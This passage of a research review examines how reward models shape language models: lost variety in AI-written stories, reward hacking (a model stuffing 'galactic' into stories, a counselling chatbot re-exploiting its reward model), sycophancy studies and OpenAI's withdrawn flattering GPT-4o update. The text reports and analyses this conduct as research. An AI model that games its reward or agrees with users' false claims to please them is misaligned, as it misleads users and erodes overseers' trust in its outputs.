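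Creative writing lost much of its variety. Among 16 stories on the same prompt, the base model produced the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories, and the fully trained models produced about 2.6. The trained models' wording became more varied even as their stories became more alike, so a measure of rare words would not have detected this loss.

Quality improved greatly over the same period, at least according to GPT-4.1 mini, which preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Another version, trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, kept nearly all of its variety but won only about half of its comparisons. Some of the lost variety was probably incoherent or irrelevant writing.

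Karouzos and colleagues could separate good variety from bad only on tasks with checkable answers. When they counted only correct answers, between 57% and 64% of the loss of variety remained on mathematics, but less than 10% remained on one set of programming problems. There is no equivalent figure for stories, so the 2.6 distinct stories may include most of the good ones, or training may have removed excellent stories along with the bad.

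*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* gives the clearest example of damage from a reward model itself. The researchers trained a language model for 200 steps on scores from a reward model that had learned from Reddit readers' choices. By the end, almost all of the language model's stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Its reward kept rising while its score on a separate writing benchmark fell from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8.

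Typicality bias doesn't explain this well, because "galactic" is not a typical word in a short story. The model had apparently found something that the reward model scored too highly and repeated it everywhere, so reward training can make stories more alike even when it also makes them odd.

### Stories by models and by people

Even recent models write stories that resemble one another. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) took 10,272 human-written short stories, mostly from published anthologies, and used a language model to infer a writing prompt from each. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote 51,336 stories from those prompts. One of the five, Gemini 3 Flash, then described every story using 304 features, such as how often the plot jumps in time.

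The typical stories of different AI models were closer to each other than to the typical human story, with average distances of 4.3 and 6.6 respectively. Human stories also varied more, lying on average about a fifth further from their own centre than a single model's stories did from theirs.

Readers can easily recognise the differences. The narrator explained the theme in 77% of the AI stories and 52% of the human ones, and 79% of the AI stories had no subplots, compared with 57% of the human ones. Removing clichés and other signs of AI writing from Gemini's sentences hardly affected a program's ability to identify Gemini's stories from their narrative features. Rewarding better sentences would probably do little to change these plots.

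Russell and colleagues also measured rarity, using the distance from each story to its 25 nearest neighbours. Of the human stories, 24.7% were among the rarest tenth of all stories, compared with 7.1% of the AI ones. This gap is probably exaggerated, because the collection contains five AI stories for every human one, often with the same premise, so an AI story is more likely to have close neighbours. The features also came from a search for differences between the sources, which would tend to separate the groups.

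The comparison of spread avoids the first problem, but it measures thousands of human stories by many authors against stories from one model at a time. A single novelist might be as repetitive as a model. The comparison is still relevant if many writers will rely on the same few models. A smaller comparison in June 2026, with ten models and human stories from Reddit, also found that the models' narratives were more alike than people's.

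Using several chatbots may not add much variety. *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* (Dolan, 2026) describes research by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett in which chatbots matched or exceeded people on individual creative tasks but gave answers very similar to one another's.

None of this proves that reward models suppressed excellent unusual stories. Russell and colleagues treat rarity as a sign of originality, but a muddled story can be rare too. The models had also been through several kinds of training, whose effects the comparison cannot separate.

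### People who write with models

People who write with these models can also produce more similar work. An article from Duke University summarises an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in which writers who used GPT-4 produced more creative stories than those working alone, but the assisted stories were more alike. Each writer therefore has a good reason to use the model, even if readers get less variety.

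Karouzos and colleagues cite two similar findings from 2024. Padmakumar and He found that essays people wrote with a trained model were less diverse in content, and Anderson and colleagues found that people who brainstormed with ChatGPT came up with ideas more like one another's.

These experiments are evidence of a real effect on groups of writers, but they do not show what happened to the best writers. If an assistant mainly improves weak stories, average quality can rise and variety can fall while the few brilliant stories stay as they were. The group averages could look the same if strong writers accepted a model's conventional suggestions in place of their own stranger ideas, which would be more worrying.

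### Rewards for rare answers

The most direct remedy is to reward variety during training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several methods for doing this. DivPO selects training answers that are both rare and high in quality. CRPO adds rewards for novelty and surprise to the reward for usefulness.

A simple bonus for rarity helps good and bad unusual work equally. With β = 0.1, adding 0.20 to the reward of every rare answer would cancel the gap in the earlier example, but also multiply the odds of every bad rare answer by 7.4. The novelty measure has to be good too. In Nik Khah and Bahreini's tests, a small judge model usually rated scrambled text as more creative than an intact story.

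DivPO's quality requirement makes it better suited to unconventional excellence if the quality score is fair. If a reward model gives a brilliant, strange story a mediocre score, the story's rarity may never count in its favour.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each answer's reward by the model's probability of giving that answer, which should lead the model to give answers in proportion to their rewards. If the unusual answer had a reward of 1.0 and the conventional one 1.2, the model would give the unusual answer 45% of the time. But reward models trained on comparisons have no fixed zero, and adding 10 to both rewards would raise that figure to almost 50%. The method is easier to justify for tasks where zero reward has a clear meaning, such as a wrong answer.

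### Asking for several answers at once

Users can recover some variety without retraining the model. Zhang and colleagues ask a model for five answers with a probability for each, a method they call verbalized sampling. Given the opening "Without a goodbye", one model kept writing about a woman named Elara who had vanished from her partner's bed. With the new prompt, its stories were about a friend's email, the last star going out and a DJ collapsing at work.

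In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer at a time. The researchers also asked people to rate pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer at a time | A list of answers | Answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

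For jokes, just asking for a list gave nearly all of the benefit. The probabilities mattered more for poems and stories, but they may not help on other tasks. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested lists of up to 100 answers to simple questions. GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8% with a plain request for all the answers and 77.6% with Zhang and colleagues' original prompt.

The experiment with Tulu suggests that a model keeps much of its variety after training, even though ordinary requests don't bring it out. After the preference stage, verbalized sampling still produced a variety score of around 30%, nearly three times the score for ordinary requests. This is encouraging for unusual writing because a reader can look at five stories and choose an unusual one.

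The quality of that story is less certain. The paper's headline 25.7% improvement in human ratings is for variety. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, rated quality, and its scores fell somewhat under the basic version of the method, though less for larger models. If a developer then used a reward model to pick the best of the five, any bias against unusual work would return.

Sakana AI's *String Seed of Thought* uses randomness more directly. It prompts the model to write a random string of characters and use it to choose an answer. Sakana AI reports that this beat other methods on a test of novelty. Choosing at random stops the model from always giving its most likely answer, but it doesn't make a brilliant idea more likely to be chosen than a dull one.

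### Reward models that explain their verdicts

Some developers hope that a reward model will judge stories better if it writes out its reasons. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on more than 4,000 pairs of stories that professional screenwriters had compared. Its choices matched the screenwriters' on 68% of test pairs, and a story-writing model trained on those choices beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on overall quality.

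Using screenwriters' judgments should make the reward model less dependent on popular taste. But Li and colleagues also added comparisons made by language models, and kept only those where all the models agreed. This filter would have removed an unusual story that divided the models from the extra data, even if screenwriters would have loved it.

The explaining reward model in *Writing-Zero* has a similar weakness. It resisted the needless self-praise that an ordinary reward model had encouraged, but *Writing-Zero* used an ordinary reward model to choose the training data. This cut 30,000 pairs of texts to about 10,000, favouring pairs in which the preferred text had a high score and a clear lead. If the ordinary model underrated a strange and excellent text, the explaining model probably never learned from it.

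*UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to write its own criteria for each request, which for a scary story might include atmosphere and a plot twist. The 8-billion-parameter model agreed with the reference verdicts on 80.7% of LitBench's story pairs, up from 68.8% before this training. According to the paper, those verdicts came from other companies' models, so the figure is weak evidence about expert taste.

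The reward model generates its criteria before it processes the stories, so, like a marking guide, it can penalise a story that succeeds in a way the criteria don't cover. For example, a scary story that works because almost nothing happens could lose for lacking a twist. Written criteria at least let a developer see why the story lost, which a single score does not.

Rules outside the reward model can matter even more. In Wei and colleagues' system, a text gains 2 points for beating a rival and loses 2 for failing to. A long story also loses 5 points if the model didn't plan it first, so an unplanned long story that wins its comparison gets −3, which is worse than the −2 for a planned one that loses. The rule may help most long stories hold together, but it discourages improvised ones, however good they are.

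### Penalties for exploits found during training

The paper that reported the "galactic" stories also tested a way to stop such habits from spreading. Every five training steps, a language model reads a sample of recent outputs, looks for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to favour, and can add one new penalty. A second model then checks every output and deducts 0.5 from the reward for each penalty that applies.

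The writing model finished at 60.5 on the benchmark with these penalties and 54.8 without them. Its best score was also higher with the penalties, at 62.1 against 58.9. The reward model gave the stories written with penalties lower scores on average, which supports the view that some of the extra reward in ordinary training came from exploits.

The method is unlikely to directly penalise a story unlike all the others, because a pattern must appear in answers to at least two prompts before the method can penalise it. But the penalty then applies to every story that uses the pattern, even one that uses it well. It discourages an overrated habit without raising the score of good unusual work, and the same reward model still ranks the remaining stories.

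Repairing a reward model may be harder than catching its mistakes. The researchers tried to repair one for a counselling chatbot by adding about 15,000 pairs of answers that taught it to reject known exploits. The reward model's accuracy barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, and the chatbot soon exploited it again, mostly in new ways.

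## What happens to honest disagreement

A scorer might mark down a conventional, well-written answer for contradicting the user, contradicting the common view or admitting uncertainty. A scorer can have one of these faults without the others. If a user claims that the Earth is flat, a correction contradicts the user but agrees with the common view, so a scorer that favours agreement with users would underrate it, while one that favours popular opinions would not. An answer that calls the evidence mixed may contradict nobody and still lose marks for sounding unsure.

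Essay scoring provides weaker evidence about honest disagreement than about style. The classic programs did not check facts or follow an argument, so they could not detect dissent. They could penalise a dissenting essay only if it used unfamiliar words or an unfamiliar structure. E-rater gave high scores to some essays that merely agreed with the claim in the question, probably because they repeated key phrases. An essay that used the same phrases to reject the claim might have gained as much. Essay scoring also involves no user whom agreement might please, so the evidence on honest dissent has to come mainly from reward models and model judges.

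### A false claim and three answers

Sycophancy means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of the truth. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use the example of a user who asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and guesses that it can. Muscle cannot turn into fat. A chatbot could correct the user, hedge ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is no") or agree.

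In *One Bias After Another*, Fein and colleagues say that a reward model that can judge the question should rank the direct correct answer first, then the hedged correct answer, then the wrong one. Labellers can upset this order in several ways.

| The labeller | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges accurately | Correction | Hedge | Agreement |
| Shares the user's mistake | Agreement | Hedge | Correction |
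| Knows the truth but wants the user to feel supported | Agreement | Hedge | Correction |
| Knows the truth but takes doubt for ignorance | Correction | Agreement | Hedge |

A mistaken labeller and a supportive one leave identical labels, but checking the facts would change only the mistaken labeller's choices.

The errors can also combine. Suppose 40% of labellers share the user's false belief, 20% mistake doubt for ignorance and 40% judge accurately. The direct correction beats agreement in 60% of comparisons, but the hedged one does so in only 40%. A reward model trained on these labels would score the false answer above the hedged true one, even though most labellers know the truth. The false answer would beat the direct correction only if more than half the labellers preferred it, whether from ignorance or kindness.

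### Do labellers reward agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset for training chatbots. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a regression predicted the labellers' choices from these features. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors. Labellers also tended to prefer truthful answers, and no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

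Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge both whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it (*From Preference Data to Personalization*). The table shows the percentage of cases in which the more agreeable answer was preferred, minus the percentage in which the less agreeable one was.

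| Dataset and labellers | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: crowd workers in the role of the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena: users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment: annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and some of it is a preference for agreeing with users who are right. The three datasets differ sharply on invalid moral claims. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people reward agreement more when they judge answers to their own prompts, because they hold the misconceptions those prompts contain. The high figure for Chatbot Arena fits this, but the datasets also differ in their questions, answers and instructions, so the comparison can't confirm it.

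Even a weak preference for agreement can matter after training. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the HH-RLHF comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.35. With β = 0.1, and if the answers differed in no other way, training would multiply the odds of the more agreeable answer by about 35. For Community Alignment, the multiplier would be 2.7. These figures include both deserved and undeserved agreement, which a good reward model could learn to distinguish.

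### How reward models treat a user's mistakes

Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained the mistake, the correction usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

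This was a severe test, because the researchers generated 4,096 candidates for each false answer and used another reward model to choose the best. The bare corrections gave no explanation, so the 95% partly reflects a reasonable preference for answers that give reasons.

Fein and colleagues used a fairer design. They kept only the questions that a reward model got right when the user expressed no opinion, then added a suggestion from the user. When the suggestion was wrong, the five reward models chose it in 24% to 63% of cases. One model chose 58% of wrong suggestions and 99.6% of correct ones, which looks like a strong tendency to follow the user. The oldest model chose 63% of wrong suggestions but only 60% of correct ones, although it had chosen all of those correct answers when there was no suggestion. Merely changing the prompt seems to have altered its choices, so deference probably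 does not explain all of its errors.

Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each prompt and scored them with three public reward models. On 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. The two sets of answers came from different instructions, so they may also have differed in tone, as the researchers acknowledge. Some prompts contained no mistake to correct, such as one that asked for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggested blue.

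Flattery can also be a matter of tone. Bharadwaj and colleagues included flattery among the features they added to answers, for example by praising the user's "insightful question" about exercise. Model judges preferred the flattering versions about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred them about 50% of the time. The reward models preferred them about as often as people did, but frequently in different cases. This experiment is better evidence that model judges favour praise than that they endorse false claims.

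### What training does to agreement

Shapira and colleagues derive how a reward model's preferences change a chatbot's behaviour. Let M(agree) be the average of exp(reward / β) over the agreeing answers that the chatbot would give before reward training, and M(correct) the same average over its corrections. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of agreement by

M(agree) / M(correct)

If this ratio is 2, a chatbot that agreed with a false claim half the time will agree 67% of the time, while one that agreed 1% of the time will agree 2% of the time. A chatbot that rarely agreed with the claim therefore changes little.

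Very high rewards have a large effect on these averages, so a few outstanding corrections can reverse the result. Suppose every agreeing answer gets a reward of 1, one correction in 20 gets 3 and the other corrections get 0. A chatbot that starts by agreeing half the time ends up agreeing 58% of the time with β = 1, but only 26% of the time with β = 0.5. Stronger training (a lower β) makes the chatbot more truthful here because the reward model scores the outstanding corrections highly. If it gave them ordinary scores, stronger training would increase agreement.

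The experiments also show that optimising for reward can increase or reduce sycophancy. When Shapira and colleagues generated several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement rose on prompts where the reward model had favoured it and fell on the others. Sharma and colleagues found that some kinds of sycophancy, such as tailoring feedback to what the user liked, increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But sycophancy was already present when that stage began, and using the same reward model to choose the best of several answers reduced some kinds.

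A model judge's marking guide can add to the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for 20 values, including supportiveness and empathy, that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. For each value, they asked Claude to write one guide that emphasised it and another that emphasised its opposite, without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

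After 1,000 training steps, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases under the emphasising guides, 36.9% under the opposing guides and 37.9% under a neutral judge. The effect is small, given that the researchers had looked for troublesome values. Another 20 values, chosen at random, produced differences in both directions. However, the gap was still growing when training stopped.

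In a separate test of 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Developers can evidently train a chatbot that rarely endorses false claims, at least on this test. Adding a short profile of the user just before the question raised the rate for every model, by an average of 7 points. Some sycophancy therefore depends on what a chatbot is told about its user, as well as on its rewards.

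### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed this behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

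OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and training data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". If so, the ratings reward encouraged flattery that the main signal had been restraining.

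The update did well on OpenAI's usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers' objection was sound, but they were a minority, and the users' ratings outweighed it.

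This evidence is important because it comes from a product with very many users. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it had changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and block a release over concerns about behaviour even when the measurements looked good.

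### Expressions of doubt

Early tests found that scorers favoured confidence over doubt. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) compared copies of the same answer with high and low confidence ratings attached, and all the reward models it tested tended to prefer the high-confidence copies. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that model judges, including GPT-4o, marked answers down for phrases stating how certain they were, especially phrases that expressed doubt.

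The problem persists in newer reward models. Fein and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 9 to 31 percentage points, depending on the reward model, when the correct answer was hedged. Preferring directness makes sense when the answer is right, but the reward models usually preferred it when the answer was wrong too. On school mathematics problems, the four newer models preferred a hedged wrong answer to the same answer without the hedge at most 5.6% of the time. On a set of factual questions, one of those four preferred the hedged version 63% of the time, so the bias depends on the subject.

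Training on such rewards can teach a language model to sound certain whether or not it is right. However, the experiment used only one stock phrase, "I'm not entirely sure", which doesn't explain the doubt. An answer that explained which part of the evidence was weak might score higher.

### When most answers are wrong

Few researchers have tested how scorers treat a correct minority view. Sharma and colleagues came fairly close with their hardest misconceptions, because many labellers probably shared them. Crowd workers, who could not look anything up, chose the true answer less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. But the false answer also agreed with the user, so the test does not separate deference to the user from belief in a popular error.

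Other evidence comes from mathematics and puzzles, where researchers ask a language model the same question many times. The "majority" here is the model's most frequent answer, which is very different from a scientific consensus. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) had three open models each answer 150 competition problems 16 times. The most frequent answer was right 78.4% of the time. In 43% of the cases where it was wrong, at least one of the 16 answers was right, so even a perfect judge of those answers could have corrected fewer than half of the errors.

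Some methods are fairly good at finding a correct answer that was outvoted. *PoTRE* (2026) describes a system that weighs the reasoning behind several candidate answers. When wrong answers outnumbered a single correct one, the system recovered the correct answer in 22% to 41% of cases, depending on the model, while a majority vote would have recovered none. These figures don't count any correct majorities that the system overturned.

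*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (Korman, 2026) uses a second model to score each answer by how well the reasoning fits it. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, this raised accuracy from 75.3% with majority voting to 96.9%, so the method must often have picked a correct answer that the vote missed. It may do less well on other questions, because a Countdown answer is a complete arithmetic expression and reveals much more of the solution than the single number that answers a school word problem.

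Training on majority votes may do less harm than these errors suggest. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) finds that the errors in such rewards are specific to each prompt, so they don't consistently push the model in one direction. A reward model's preference for confident answers does push consistently, because it applies to every prompt, but the effect was small in this experiment. An ordinary reward model scored 0.982 on a measure where 1 means the same average direction as training on the true answers. Still, whenever the majority is wrong, the correct minority answer gets no reward.

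### Telling sound dissent from error

Some scepticism towards dissent is justified, because most answers that contradict a well-established view are wrong. Suppose one such answer in 50 is correct, and a judge approves 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Only about 16% of the answers it approves will be correct. If better checking means the judge approves only 1% of the wrong answers, that figure rises to 65%. Being more lenient without checking better would let in far more wrong answers than correct ones.

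Overruling the majority answer has worked best when answers can be checked. Ma and Zhang had each model write eight programs to solve a problem, and replaced the majority answer only if at least six programs agreed on a different one. This corrected 2.6 answers per 100 without making any correct answers wrong. About 22 answers per 100 had been wrong, so the programs fixed roughly one error in eight. Requiring only five programs to agree corrected 2.8 answers per 100 but made 0.7 correct ones wrong. Asking the same model to reason again rarely changed the answer. A more accurate model corrected up to 9 answers per 100, but combining the models was not clearly better than using the more accurate one alone.

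Expert labels are promising, but none of these experiments trained a reward model on them and then measured how it scored dissent. Sharma and colleagues estimated how much perfect labels could help by having an imaginary judge that always preferred the truth choose the best of 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, about 25% of the chosen answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 75% when Claude 2's reward model chose. Real experts would make mistakes, so their labels would probably help less. Adding a request for truthful answers to the reward model's input also helped, but much less than the imaginary judge did.

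Supplying evidence can help too. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that when a user and an apparently reliable source disagreed in the same prompt, language models more often sided with the source. These models were answering questions, not scoring answers, so a model judge might behave differently. A false claim attributed to a trusted source could also mislead it. The paper also warns that reducing sycophancy could make models less responsive to context in general, which would make evidence less useful.

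Developers can also try to correct the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from answers that agree with a false claim, set at

penalty = β × log(M(agree) / M(correct))

or zero if the result is negative. In the earlier example with β = 1, the penalty is 0.33, which would keep agreement at 50% instead of letting it rise to 58%. It stops training from making sycophancy worse but does not remove what was there before. The developer also has to know which claims are false, and a penalty on all agreement would hurt users who are right. Shapira and colleagues have not tested the method in training, although they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model chose the best of several answers.

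In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, retraining reward models on examples of unwanted flattery raised their disagreement with people over flattery from 40.6% to 44.4%. This was apparently because the models already chose flattering answers slightly less often than people did, and the retraining widened that gap.

Fein and colleagues found a direction in each reward model's internal activity that separated hedged answers from direct ones, and removed it. This almost eliminated the average loss of accuracy from hedging and left accuracy on a general test unchanged. The method worked less well for agreement, where they could not reduce the reward models' preference for answers that endorse users' mistakes without side effects, such as a weaker preference for agreeing with users who were right.
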